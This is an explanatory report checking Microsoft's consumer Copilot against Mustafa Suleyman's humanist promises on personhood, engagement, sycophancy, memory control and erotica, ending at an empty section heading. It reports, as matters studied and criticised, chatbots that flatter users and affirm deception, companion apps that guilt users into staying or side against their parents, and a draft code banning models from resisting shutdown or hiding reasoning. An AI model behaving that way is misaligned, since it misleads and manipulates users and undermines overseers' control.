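# Copilot and Microsoft AI's humanist principles: the companion, the Mico avatar and the ban on erotica

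## What Microsoft AI promised and how to check it

Copilot is Microsoft's consumer AI chatbot. In 2024 and 2025 Microsoft AI, the division that built it, marketed it as an "AI companion", meaning a chatbot that offers its user a lasting personal relationship. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, promised that Copilot would serve people without trying to capture their attention, would not pose as a person, and would not offer erotica. Did Copilot keep those promises?

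As far as outsiders can tell, Microsoft AI has kept its promises only in part. Some concern the product's design, which anyone can inspect. Others concern Copilot's effects on its users, for which there is much less public evidence. Two features Microsoft launched alongside the promises also lasted less than a year. In August 2026 the company ended group chats and removed Mico, Copilot's animated character, from voice mode.

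### Suleyman, Pi and the two Copilots

Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google, and later the startup Inflection. Inflection designed its chatbot, Pi (short for "personal intelligence"), more for friendly and supportive conversation than for office work. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), Suleyman dated his worry about AI that seems conscious to when Inflection began making Pi.

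In March 2024 Suleyman moved to Microsoft with several Inflection researchers to lead a new consumer AI unit that included Copilot. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches a person at most mental tasks) on its own, and had capped the size of the models it could train. Even in October 2025 Microsoft had only begun to put its own models into Copilot. Much of what Suleyman's team controlled was therefore the layer around the model. Microsoft's transparency note for the consumer product says that Copilot forms an answer from the user's prompt, the recent conversation, a system message (standing instructions from Microsoft) and, where they help, web search results. The promises had to take effect largely through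 those instructions, the memory feature and the interface.

Microsoft also sells Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product that comes with its office software and works inside programs such as Word and Outlook, mostly for employers. Consumer Copilot is an app and website for individuals, free to download. The talk of companionship and all the checks below concern the consumer product.

### The first companion promises

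In *An AI companion for everyone*, published on 1 October 2024, Suleyman (2024) described a Copilot that would be "by your side and always strongly aligned with your interests". He pictured it taking notes at a doctor's appointment and helping the user plan a child's birthday party or make a hard decision at the end of the day. He also said AI should strengthen "our bonds with others". He offered "unwavering support", and nothing in the essay suggests that a good companion sometimes disagrees with its user.

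User control became the theme in Microsoft's April 2025 post *Your AI Companion*. With permission, Copilot would now remember details such as the name of the user's dog or a difficult project at work. Users could choose which types of information it kept, or opt out entirely. Suleyman called this the "core promise": "You remain in control, you are the pilot". The post also raised the idea of giving Copilot an appearance, and Suleyman wrote that Copilot was "more than an AI, it's yours", meaning that it was personal to each user. Even so, the phrase fits poorly with what he wrote four months later.

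### The essay on seemingly conscious AI

Suleyman's essay mentioning Pi appeared on his own site on 19 August 2025. It is about what he calls seemingly conscious AI, meaning AI that appears conscious and so persuades people that it is. He saw no evidence that any AI is conscious, and he wanted to set that question aside because he thought the appearance would be enough to cause harm.

Suleyman's argument starts from the fact that nobody has direct access to another mind, so people infer consciousness from behaviour. They do this without effort when something talks, remembers and acts, so a system with these outward signs will strike many users as conscious, whatever is happening inside it. He expected that developers could build such a system within two or three years using a large model without special training, prompts in plain English, basic tools and ordinary code. Some users would then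 conclude that their AI could suffer, and would campaign for its rights. Rebutting them would be hard because the science is unsettled (he cites a survey that lists 22 theories of consciousness). He feared delusion and dependence among users, a new political division, and less attention to the welfare of humans and animals.

He listed eight traits that would together make an AI seem conscious:

- Language that is fluent, persuasive and emotionally resonant, which he thought models already had.
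- An empathetic personality, which developers can produce through training and prompting.
- Long and accurate memory, which gives users the sense of a persistent entity in the conversation.
- A claim of subjective experience, such as talk of what the AI likes or how a past conversation felt.
- A sense of self, which could extend to recognising its own image if it has a visual appearance.
- Intrinsic motivation, or at least the look of it, with curiosity as the obvious first drive.
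- Goal setting and planning, so that the AI breaks a vague task into steps by itself.
- Autonomy, meaning the freedom to use tools and pursue goals with few approvals.

This list was awkward for Microsoft because Copilot already had a memory and a supportive manner. Suleyman conceded that the listed capabilities are what make AI useful, so instead of banning them all, he mainly limited what an AI should claim about itself. He summed up the rule as building AI for people, not to be a digital person, and called the goal "personality without personhood". Developers should build AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI". It should not claim to have feelings such as shame, guilt or jealousy, or win sympathy by saying that it suffers or wants to live on its own. He also wanted developers to build in moments that break the illusion, and thought the law should perhaps require this.

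Suleyman thought a rule against AI claiming to be conscious could work, because in his view seemingly conscious AI will arise only if somebody engineers it. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, is less sure. In an IBM article on the same problem, Rossi saw merit in removing phrases like "I feel" but warned that the illusion can also emerge unintentionally. Developers may add natural language, memory and empathy for good practical reasons, and the combination can still seem conscious. If Rossi is right, a company could follow Suleyman's rule exactly and still release a product that users believe is conscious, so a fair check has to cover more than the disclaimers.

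### The Fall Release and what came after

Nine weeks later, on 23 October 2025, Microsoft announced the Fall Release, a set of 12 Copilot features that included Mico, group chats called Groups and a more challenging conversation style called Real Talk. Microsoft made two new promises with the release. Suleyman wrote that his team was "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Microsoft also described Copilot as "empathetic and supportive, not sycophantic", meaning that it would sometimes push back instead of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth or their interests.

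Microsoft returned to its older themes in more concrete terms. Users could edit or delete memories at any time, and Copilot would need explicit consent before accessing their email or files. Microsoft contrasted itself with companies that optimise for one-to-one engagement, and said it was developing ways to measure Copilot's "social intelligence", including how it "grows conversations". That last measure deserves some suspicion because it could closely resemble a measure of engagement.

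The refusal to build erotica dates from the same week. Rogelberg (2025) reported it on 24 October in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI...*.

Two weeks after the Fall Release, Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, applied the same language to a much larger project. He defined humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. It would be subordinate and controllable, tend to be domain-specific, and have real limits on its autonomy. "Humans matter more than AI", he wrote. He listed companions as one of three applications, alongside medicine and clean energy, and wanted them to support human connection and never replace it. Goldman and Kahn read the "humanist" label as a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. The announcement added little to what Microsoft had already promised for Copilot.

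Suleyman has since made the principle stricter. According to Ghauri's *I felt sad you didn't talk to me yesterday*, he told the writer Azeem Azhar in a February 2026 interview that a chatbot should never claim hurt feelings or make users feel guilty for staying away. That September, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), Suleyman opposed training AI to act as though it had feelings or rights. In December, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings...* quoted him calling the protection of model welfare "very dangerous" because it would make models extremely difficult to control.

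### Which promises count

It is unfair to judge a product by principles that its makers announced after they shipped it. Three of the promises predate the Fall Release: stronger human ties (October 2024), user control (April 2025) and not posing as a person (August 2025). Microsoft made the promises on engagement and sycophancy on launch day, in the same announcement as the features, so it knew what product it was describing. Its refusal to offer erotica became public within a day of the launch and applied to what Copilot would offer from then on.

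The rule Suleyman set out in August applies to the avatar, although Microsoft had already publicly floated a visual appearance for Copilot in April. He had nine weeks before the launch to reconcile the avatar with the rule, and he had no obligation to launch an avatar at all.

Neither the November announcement nor the draft code of conduct that Microsoft AI released for public consultation in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) counts as a separate standard. The draft's core message, as summarised in KIRO 7's *Microsoft’s new ‘Humanist AI’ rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026), is again that people matter more than AI. But the draft is a poor test of a chatbot from 2025. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) describes a code for Microsoft's in-house models that bans them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, and *Microsoft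 unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) notes that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

### Values, designs and effects

A company's stated values, its product's features and the product's effects on users each need separate evidence. "You remain in control" is a stated value, and a button that deletes a memory is a design choice. Whether people know about the button, use it and end up with less personal information stored is an effect that someone has to measure. A value may not lead to a matching design, or the design may not have the intended effect. Microsoft may sincerely want to bring people together and build group chats for that purpose, and users may still spend their evenings alone with the chatbot.

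Commercial pressure makes the gap wider. The IBM article points out that human-like interaction tends to keep people coming back, so a company that judges its products by engagement has a reason to make them more like people. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025) describes the large AI companies as racing to win long-term users. Designing chatbots to answer the most personal requests may raise engagement, at some risk to privacy and emotional well-being. This doesn't prove that Microsoft gave in to the pressure, but a statement of good intentions is weak evidence that it didn't.

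### Six checks and four verdicts

The promises reduce to six checks.

| Check | Kept if | Broken if | Evidence that could show it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot does not pose as a person | It presents itself as an AI and claims no feelings, suffering or wish for independence | It makes such claims by design or as a regular pattern | Test conversations, Microsoft's instructions to the model, the behaviour of Mico, surveys of what users believe |
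| It does not chase engagement | Microsoft steers by something other than time spent, and Copilot lets people leave | Copilot nags or guilts users into returning, or staff work to targets for session length | Notifications, replies to a goodbye, internal targets, accounts from staff |
| It strengthens ties between people | Users have more or better contact with others because of it | It displaces human contact | Studies that follow users over time against a comparison group |
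| It is not sycophantic | It corrects errors and questions bad plans in its ordinary setting | It regularly praises bad ideas or drops a right answer under pressure | Repeated tests with known right answers |
| The user stays in control | People can see, edit and delete what it remembers, and the controls work | It stores or uses personal data without permission, or deletion fails | Settings, privacy documents, hands-on tests |
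| It offers no erotica or simulated romance | It declines both, for adults too | Microsoft sells a mode for either, or simple requests regularly succeed | Published rules, test prompts, reported conversations |

A few of these need judgement. Heavy use does not by itself break the promise on engagement, because people also return to things that help them. Checking that promise means looking at Microsoft's aims and the tricks it uses to achieve them. The promise about sycophancy covers Copilot as a whole, so a blunter style that users must switch on can only partly satisfy it. The promise about human ties is the hardest to check, because no feature can show that those ties grew stronger. Romance and erotica share a check because Suleyman's August essay lists people falling in love with their AI among the signs of trouble, although the refusal Rogelberg reported concerned erotica.

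Each check ends in one of four verdicts. "Kept" means that the design matches the promise, no serious pattern of failure is known and, if the promise is about people's lives, measurements support it. "Partly kept" means that Microsoft delivered a real part of the promise but left a gap that an ordinary user would notice, or delivered it only for a time. "Broken" means that the design contradicts the promise or that Microsoft did not fix repeated failures. One strange conversation is not enough, because chatbots' answers vary. "Cannot be told" means that the deciding evidence is not public. Microsoft holds usage logs that could settle several of these questions, so this verdict is not evidence that the company kept its promise.

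## Checking the companion design: Mico, memory, Groups and Real Talk

### From a trial face to Mico

In July 2025, three months before the Fall Release, Microsoft began testing Copilot Appearance, an animated face that smiled, nodded and made other gestures during voice conversations. Testers had to turn the face on in the voice settings and could turn it off at any time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft revives Clippy as an AI blob*. Thurrott's *Copilot Appearance Gives Real-time Expressions to Microsoft’s AI Assistant* reports that Microsoft offered it only to selected users in the US, UK and Canada.

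A second experiment followed on 29 September. Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* describes 40 animated portraits that could speak with the user and were too stylised to be mistaken for photographs. Microsoft restricted them to adults, limited the time per session and per day, and promised clear signs that the user was dealing with AI. Its announcement of Mico a month later mentions none of these safeguards.

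Mico is a floating blob with a cartoon face. It changes colour, spins, and wears glasses in study mode. Its expression also follows the conversation. Jacob Andreou, who ran product and growth at Microsoft AI, told the Associated Press that the face changes when the user talks about something sad (Newsday, 2025). Only US users got Mico at launch. It was optional, as Microsoft said, but Warren reported in *Meet Mico, Microsoft’s AI version of Clippy* that it was on by default in voice mode.

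So the face, which users once had to turn on, was now on by default. Microsoft had reason to expect that many users would not want it. In an April 2025 interview, Kantrowitz's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman compared avatars to Marmite, the British spread that people either love or hate. He said some testers loved having a Copilot with its own name and expressions, while others preferred to read the facts and leave.

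### Copilot against Suleyman's trait list

The eight traits in Suleyman's August 2025 essay are the obvious test of whether a face like this breaks the promise not to pose as a person. A month earlier, he had made a rather different forecast, saying on a YouTube show that Copilot "will certainly have a kind of permanent identity" and would live in a room and age. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Copilot will evolve into a "real friend"* reports his reasoning, which was that he likes objects with scuff marks because wear creates a sense of ownership, and he missed that in digital products.

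The table marks which of the eight traits Copilot had in late October 2025, and which Microsoft or Suleyman meant to add.

| Trait | Copilot in late October 2025 | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent, emotionally resonant language | Had it | Suleyman thought that current models had already reached this point |
| Empathetic personality | Had it | Microsoft's own launch description was "empathetic and supportive" |
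| Long and accurate memory | Had it in part, more on the way | Long-term memory was live; recall of past conversations was starting to roll out |
| Claim of subjective experience | Lacked it in words | Microsoft announced no such claims, but Mico's face acted out emotional reactions |
| Sense of self | Had it in part, more forecast | Copilot had a named character with a face; the permanent identity, room and ageing were still a forecast |
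| Intrinsic motivation | Lacked it | Microsoft announced no drives or curiosity of Copilot's own |
| Goal setting and planning | Had it in part | Copilot could book a hotel or fill out forms, but the user set the goal |
| Autonomy | Had a little, more planned | It acted in the browser with permission; Suleyman wanted it to become more proactive |

By this count, Copilot had two of the traits fully and four partly, and it lacked two. That doesn't break Suleyman's rule, because he accepted that such capabilities make AI useful.

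Mico's sad face is harder to excuse on those grounds. Suleyman asked developers to build AI that maximises usefulness "while minimizing markers of consciousness", and a face that appears to share the user's mood is such a marker. Andreou described Mico as moving "as it gets excited with you" and spoke of a companion "that you can really feel". Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft wants its AI Copilot app to lure Gen Z from rivals*, reports that Suleyman had been adding pauses and shifts in volume to make Copilot sound more human. The voice may matter even more than the face, because human-like hesitation makes it less obvious that the speaker is a machine, while Mico is still plainly a blob.

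The July forecast conflicts with the essay more directly. In August, Suleyman called for breaks in the illusion, including "indicators of a lack of singular personhood", to remind users that they are not talking to a single, continuous person. A permanent identity that ages in its own room would give the opposite impression. The essay does not mention the forecast, so he may have changed his mind in between. The Fall Release did not give Copilot a room or an age, though Warren still saw Mico as part of the same plan to give it an identity.

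Microsoft defends its design as a middle way. Andreou told the Associated Press that some developers were avoiding any kind of embodiment while others were enabling AI girlfriends, and that neither path appealed to Microsoft. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, partly supported this in the same story, saying that expert users may want an AI that acts like a machine, but that people who trust machines less are better served by technology that feels a little more human. Suleyman told eWeek that he was "in no way against" emotionally intelligent AI. In eWeek's *Interview With Microsoft AI CEO About the Danger of Considering AI Conscious*, he said that people got "just basic kindness and being listened to" from it, and that the risk lay in mishandling it.

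The critics were more uneasy about the overall direction than about any one feature. In *Microsoft Puts a Face to Their (Bad) AI Bot Name*, M.G. Siegler, a technology writer who tried Copilot Appearance, found the face simple and cartoony and was unsure how to feel about the trend towards human-like AI. Francesca Rossi is firmer, saying in IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious* that AI "is just an assistant, or an agent". IBM competes with Microsoft and benefits from the contrast, but Suleyman had indeed chosen the opposite approach. In April he had told Kantrowitz that his team was "declaring that it is an AI companion, not a tool".

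Microsoft partly kept its humanist principles in the companion's design. As far as is known, Copilot isn't designed to claim that it is human, suffers or wants independence, and Mico's shape keeps it from being mistaken for a real person. But Microsoft turned Mico on by default, so any US user of voice mode could see its face act out emotions.

### Memory and the user's control

Copilot's memory grew in stages. In April 2025 Suleyman told Kantrowitz that it would remember the main facts of a user's life, such as a marriage, children or a home town, and gradually learn the user's preferred style of answer. He warned that it would not be perfect. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's head of AI wants to create an artificial overly-attached companion* quotes him describing a much larger ambition, a companion with "a memory of everything that you've shared with it".

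The Fall Release went some way towards that. Users could ask Copilot to remember, for instance, that they were training for a marathon, and it could bring this up in later conversations. Connectors also let Copilot search users' files, email and calendars in services such as OneDrive, Gmail and Google Calendar. Mico used the same memory to bring up facts about users and their projects.

As Microsoft describes them, the controls match the promise. Users could view, edit or delete what Copilot had stored about them, and Microsoft applied its consent rule to every connector. No independent test of whether deletion works has come to light, nor has any serious pattern of failure.

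A harder problem is that people may not want to use the controls. Suleyman himself raised this in his August essay, where he described an AI with a long memory and a sense of self and asked readers to imagine one they had owned for some time: "How would it feel to delete it?" *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a user of Replika, a companion app, who came to feel responsible for the chatbot's existence, worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it, and for a day could not bring themselves to open a conversation.

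Knox and colleagues trace this kind of distress to what they call the absence of natural endpoints. Human relationships end through death, distance or drift, while an AI companion can continue indefinitely, and users may feel guilty about abandoning it. Their paper is conceptual. It proposes causes and harms for others to test and does not test any product. Still, it suggests that the permanent identity Suleyman forecast could have weakened users' control even if the delete button worked. Having the companion age would not obviously help, because users may find an old companion harder to delete than a new one.

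Microsoft did not ship that identity, and there is no sign that Copilot users felt unable to delete their data. It promised control over the product and supplied the controls, so the verdict on this promise is "kept".

### The engagement promise

In April, six months before he promised not to chase engagement, Suleyman told Reuters that he focused his team on the rate of successful sessions rather than screen time (Dastin, 2025, *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*). Microsoft had an AI model assess users' sentiment in anonymised chat logs to help determine which sessions succeeded. Suleyman said the rate had risen "dramatically" in four months, "and that's what we optimize for".

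This is decent evidence that the promise was more than launch marketing, but it is hard to check because Suleyman declined to state the rate. His division still tracked daily and weekly users and "usage intensity", as most makers of consumer software do. A team can track these numbers without basing product decisions on them, but outsiders cannot see which numbers this team used to decide what to build.

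In October, Andreou told the Associated Press that a companion should not flatter its users or "suck you in from a time-spent perspective". The story adds a commercial reason to believe him, which is that Microsoft gains less from holding people's attention because it depends far less on digital advertising than its big competitors do. That is a fair point, although Microsoft still depends on it to some extent. PPC Land's *Microsoft announces 12 features for Copilot in AI companion strategy* (2025) puts Microsoft's advertising business at $20 billion and reports a 21% rise in search and news advertising revenue after the company integrated Copilot.

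Advertising is only one reason to want devoted users. Nolan reported in May 2025 that Suleyman believed users who saw Copilot as a friend or therapist would find it harder to switch to a competitor. The wording is Nolan's, based on an interview Suleyman gave to Bloomberg Businessweek, and Suleyman may have put it more gently. But he had described a similar mechanism to Kantrowitz a month earlier, when he said that with memory, users would know that "the investment that you made in the last session isn't wasted". He meant this as a benefit, and it is one, but it also means that a user who leaves Copilot loses something a rival cannot immediately replace.

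A company could sincerely refuse to lengthen sessions and still pursue engagement by designing for attachment that brings people back. Some of Microsoft's language suggests this approach. It presented Portraits as a way to make Copilot "even more engaging", and TechRadar's *What if Clippy and AI cloud intelligence had a baby* interpreted Copilot Appearance as an attempt to turn occasional questions into regular use. Suleyman also spoke warmly of the "much, much longer" conversations people had with Copilot by voice. The time limits on Portraits are the best evidence against this, because they deliberately cut sessions short. Unfortunately, Microsoft said nothing about extending the limits to Mico.

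Quantum Zeitgeist's *Microsoft AI CEO Advocates To Never Build “Sex Robots”* attributes to Microsoft a 30% increase in engagement with Copilot and links it to Suleyman's October 2025 interview with MIT Technology Review. The interview contains no such figure, and the article does not say whether the 30% refers to users, visits, minutes or messages, or what period it covers. The figure should therefore not count for or against Microsoft.

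*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people's experiences with AI companions, gives some examples of what a clear breach would look like. Participants described companions that said they needed the user, called the relationship irreplaceable and kept pushing for more contact. One woman said her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and refused to believe her when she swore that she did. No comparable pattern is known for Copilot.

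We cannot tell whether Microsoft designed the companion for engagement, because its internal targets are not public. The company had a plausible alternative measure of success and no known history of guilting people into staying, but it also had a commercial interest in users becoming attached.

### Groups and ties between people

Groups was Microsoft's most direct attempt to make Copilot social. One user started a session and shared a link, which let anyone who had it join and read the same conversation, up to 32 people. Copilot could summarise the discussion, propose options, count votes and divide up tasks. Like Mico, Groups launched only in the US.

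Andreou, who used to work at Snapchat, said that people on social apps had often brought AI into group chats as a joke to "troll your friends", but he wanted Groups to be "intensely collaborative". A group of friends planning a trip could plausibly get more done this way and argue less about dates. But better coordination would strengthen their friendship only if it led to more or better time together. Axios' *Microsoft bets on friendlier AI companion called Mico* described the release as a bet that people want AI to be a social experience, and noted that so far this had "not proven to be true".

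Most of what Microsoft sold as companionship happened between one person and Copilot. Suleyman argued that these private conversations improve people's relationships indirectly. He told Kantrowitz that users vent to Copilot about a boring day or a frustration at work and can then "show up as their best self" with friends and family. He based this on users' conversations and on his weekly interviews with heavy users. Heavy users are the people most likely to be happy with the product, and interviews cannot show how they would have behaved without it.

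One of Suleyman's own examples is a 67-year-old woman who kept getting bubbles in the paint when she repainted her front door. She called Copilot for advice on sanding, then called again from the hardware shop when she forgot which paint to buy. Suleyman saw a person who felt "unblocked". Kantrowitz replied that most people have few friends they could call about such a thing, which put the bot in her "inner circle right away". Copilot filled a gap if she had nobody to ask, but if she would otherwise have rung a neighbour or a son, it replaced one of the small contacts that help keep people close.

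Companions can also come between people more directly. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* recalled that when her parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious such emotional fulfilment was to her. The reply sounds kind, but it sides with her against her parents. A companion built to be supportive could easily do this without anyone intending it, which is one reason keeping the promise about human ties depends on keeping the promise about flattery.

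We cannot tell whether Copilot makes its users emotionally dependent, because there is no known outside test of this and no known study that follows Copilot users against a comparison group. Microsoft's planned measures of "social intelligence" might have helped, but they concerned how well the AI supports group chats and creativity.

### Real Talk and sycophancy

Real Talk was the feature closest to a promise of honest disagreement. Microsoft said this optional conversation style "challenges assumptions with care" while adapting to the user's "vibe". Those aims conflict somewhat, since a user may strongly want to hear that they are right. Microsoft limited Real Talk to signed-in adults in the US, so most Copilot users could not turn it on at launch.

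The ordinary setting therefore matters more, and Suleyman's comments on it were mixed. In April he told Kantrowitz that Copilot helps users see both sides of an argument and is "not afraid to get into a disagreement", although his team was only starting to experiment with this. In the same interview he said that Copilot should come to reflect the user's values and that it could provide most of its value as "a supportive hype man".

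Andreou gave a better reason for Microsoft to avoid flattery. He conceded that users may respond more favourably to a sycophantic answer in the short term, but said that it does not move them closer to their goals. This is sensible, and it also points to a weakness in the rate of successful sessions. A model that reads users' sentiment may count flattering conversations as successes, so a team that optimises for that rate could make Copilot more sycophantic without meaning to. Microsoft may well correct for this, but it has not published enough about the measure for outsiders to know.

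The best outside evidence concerns chatbots in general. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) compared 11 leading models with human respondents and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to act for the good of others. This supports the worry that a flattering companion could damage its user's other relationships.

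Applying the 49% to Copilot would be a mistake. There is no indication that Copilot was among the systems tested, and even if it used a similar underlying model, Microsoft's standing instructions could have made it more or less agreeable. But if sycophancy is common across leading models, a company that says its chatbot is different should be able to show it, and Microsoft offered only a description and an optional mode.

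We found no outside test of Copilot for sycophancy, though one may exist. Such a test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could ask Copilot questions with known answers, dispute its correct answers and count how often it gives in, first in the default setting and then in Real Talk. Without those results, we cannot tell whether Copilot is sycophantic in either setting.

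## Checking the limits on erotica and simulated romance

A company can decline to sell erotica, so this promise is easier to check than the one about flattery. Microsoft has kept it in the sense that it offers no erotic or romantic version of Copilot. There is less evidence about how reliably Copilot refuses users' requests for erotica or simulated romance.

### What Suleyman ruled out

On 23 October 2025, the day of the Fall Release, Suleyman spoke at the Paley International Council Summit in Menlo Park, California. Newsio (2025) reports that he ruled out "simulated erotica" as a Microsoft product. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," he said. "Other companies will build that." According to Rogelberg, Suleyman also said some avatars were already heading in a "sexbot, erotica direction", which he called "very dangerous".

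Those remarks cover only erotica. The wider ban on romance comes from an interview Suleyman gave CNN shortly before the launch. Duffy, in *Microsoft AI CEO*, reports that he ruled out romantic, flirtatious and erotic content, even for adults. The list is in Duffy's words, followed only by the quotation "That's just not something that we will pursue", but Duffy attributes the whole list to Suleyman, so the ban on romance is not just a reporter's inference. He was vaguer with Elite Daily. Kerns, in *Mustafa Suleyman Says AI Can Be Your Personal "Hype Man"*, quotes him as saying that Microsoft "didn't make an app that is super romantic and persuasive", which would leave room for a mildly romantic one.

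Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI boss Mustafa Suleyman says "we will never build a sex robot"* quotes him telling MIT Technology Review, "We will never build sex robots." This is his best-known line on the subject but also the least informative, because nobody expected Microsoft to sell them. The same report more usefully describes how Copilot is supposed to respond when a user flirts with it in its Real Talk style. It should push back without judging the user, with a reply such as "Look, that's not for me". Anyone with access to Real Talk can test that. "Not for me" sounds like a personal preference, which fits a little awkwardly with Suleyman's August essay asking developers not to build AI that talks as if it had any.

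Suleyman also told CNN that he wanted "an AI that you trust your kids to use". On this view, Microsoft did not need a separate mode for young users like those some competitors were building, because Copilot would apply the same limits to everyone.

### OpenAI's plan and xAI's companions

Suleyman was setting Microsoft apart from OpenAI, which it had helped to finance. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for adults who verified their age. His stated principle was to "treat adult users like adults". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reports that Altman compared the plan to how R-rated films are handled, protecting younger users while giving adults leeway. His tone had been different in August, when he said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex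 bot avatar" to ChatGPT and described such short-term temptations as good for growth but at odds with the company's long-term goal.

Elon Musk's company xAI was already selling something closer to what Suleyman objected to. Rogelberg reports that its chatbot, Grok, could appear to paying subscribers as a companion, such as a young woman resembling an anime character. NDTV's *Microsoft AI Chief Says Won't Build Chatbots For "Simulated Erotica"* also mentions xAI's "Spicy" mode, which makes sexually explicit images.

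OpenAI never launched its adult mode, judging by news reports up to early December 2026. It first planned a release for December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the idea indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. OpenAI told the Financial Times it would first carry out "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments". TechSpot reports another reason, that the company was refocusing on other products, and both may be true. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic material.

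OpenAI moved towards Suleyman's position for teenagers. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in August 2026 for users it detects as under 18 uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Suleyman had wanted much the same from chatbots for people of any age.

By the end of 2026, the contrast between Microsoft and OpenAI was much weaker than it had looked in October 2025. Neither company offered erotica, although Microsoft had refused to build it and OpenAI had only postponed it. Microsoft differed more clearly from xAI than from OpenAI.

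### The arguments for and against an adult mode

Altman's case rests on freedom. He wrote that letting people use AI in the ways they want is an important part of OpenAI's mission, and that he wanted to do this "without being paternalistic". The argument is serious because erotic fiction is legal in most countries, and a story that an adult requests in private need not harm anyone else. Suleyman didn't really contest it. He told MIT Technology Review that people could get that kind of experience elsewhere and that Microsoft had simply made a decision as a company. Microsoft's refusal leaves adults free to go to another company, but that also means it protects only the people who stay with Copilot.

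The practical objection to an adult mode is that it depends on knowing who is an adult. Mark Cuban, the investor and television personality, told Altman that no parent would trust OpenAI's age checks and that parents would "push their kids to every other LLM" (large language model, the AI behind chatbots). OpenAI's own tests gave this worry some support. Its system estimated users' ages instead of demanding proof of identity, and The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10%. Some of those errors would have been adults mistaken for minors, so we can't tell from that figure alone how many children would have got through. If the system erred equally often in both directions, about one minor in ten would have had access to explicit chats. A company that bans erotica for everyone avoids this problem, since a wrong guess about age doesn't unlock anything sexual.

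Emotional dependence is a harder case. OpenAI's advisers warned that explicit conversations could foster unhealthy attachments and seriously harm mental health. Suleyman similarly criticised, in comments to CNN, products that let you "go off into your own world" and live in a parallel reality. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a September 2025 survey of 1,012 US adults in which nearly one in three reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. A counselling service ran the survey, and the result is so high that it needs confirmation from a representative sample before anyone relies on it.

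But a ban on erotica deals with only one route to dependence. People can become attached to a chatbot that never says anything sexual, particularly one that remembers their lives and speaks to them warmly, as Microsoft designed Copilot to do. Other safeguards address this kind of attachment more directly. In its August 2026 transparency note, Microsoft says that Copilot may suggest a break after a long continuous conversation and that it regularly informs users that AI is not human. The note doesn't give the length of conversation that triggers a reminder, or any evidence that the reminders work.

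Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune that OpenAI had seen signs of consumer demand for erotica and had to weigh this against its promise to investors that its products would benefit humanity. The Next Web reports that some investors opposed the plan because they doubted it was worth risking OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside". The work was also harder than expected. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and when engineers added it to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

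All this suggests Microsoft gave up less by refusing than it might seem. It sells software to employers, schools and families, and would have faced the same engineering trouble and a similar risk to its reputation. If Cuban was right, it also stood to gain the families that left ChatGPT. Suleyman may still be sincere, but a promise that suits a company's commercial interests is weak evidence of how the company will behave when a promise conflicts with those interests. The engagement promise is a better test of how Microsoft will behave in that situation.

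### Copilot's rules on sex, romance and age

Under Copilot's terms of use, which took effect on 24 October 2025, users may not "create or share adult content" (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft may block or remove material that breaks the rules, and may suspend people who break them. The ban predates Suleyman's statement, which he made the day before these terms took effect. Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, which date from when people had to join a waiting list to use Bing's chatbot, a forerunner of Copilot, contain the same prohibition. Suleyman was announcing that Microsoft would keep an existing policy while a competitor planned to relax its own.

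The Copilot terms don't define adult content or mention romance. A user who asks Copilot to play a devoted girlfriend, with nothing explicit, breaks no obvious rule. The evidence for a limit on such requests is Suleyman's statements and whatever instructions Microsoft gives the model. This is the main gap in the written rules, because a simulated partner is probably more likely than a single erotic story to produce the attachments Suleyman worries about.

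The usual minimum age for Copilot is 13, though some countries' laws raise it to 18. Microsoft says it may turn off or limit features for anyone under 18 and for people who use Copilot without logging in. The terms require users to give their real birthday when asked, but this is a weak check on a 12-year-old who wants an account.

These age rules complicate Suleyman's claim that a trustworthy Copilot needs no separate version for young people. Although Copilot had no such mode, Microsoft restricted both Portraits and Real Talk to adults, so it evidently considered some companion features unsuitable for minors, or at least not ready for them. Microsoft is also much more cautious in its terms than Suleyman was with CNN. It describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and does not guarantee that it will work as intended.

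### Does Copilot follow the rules?

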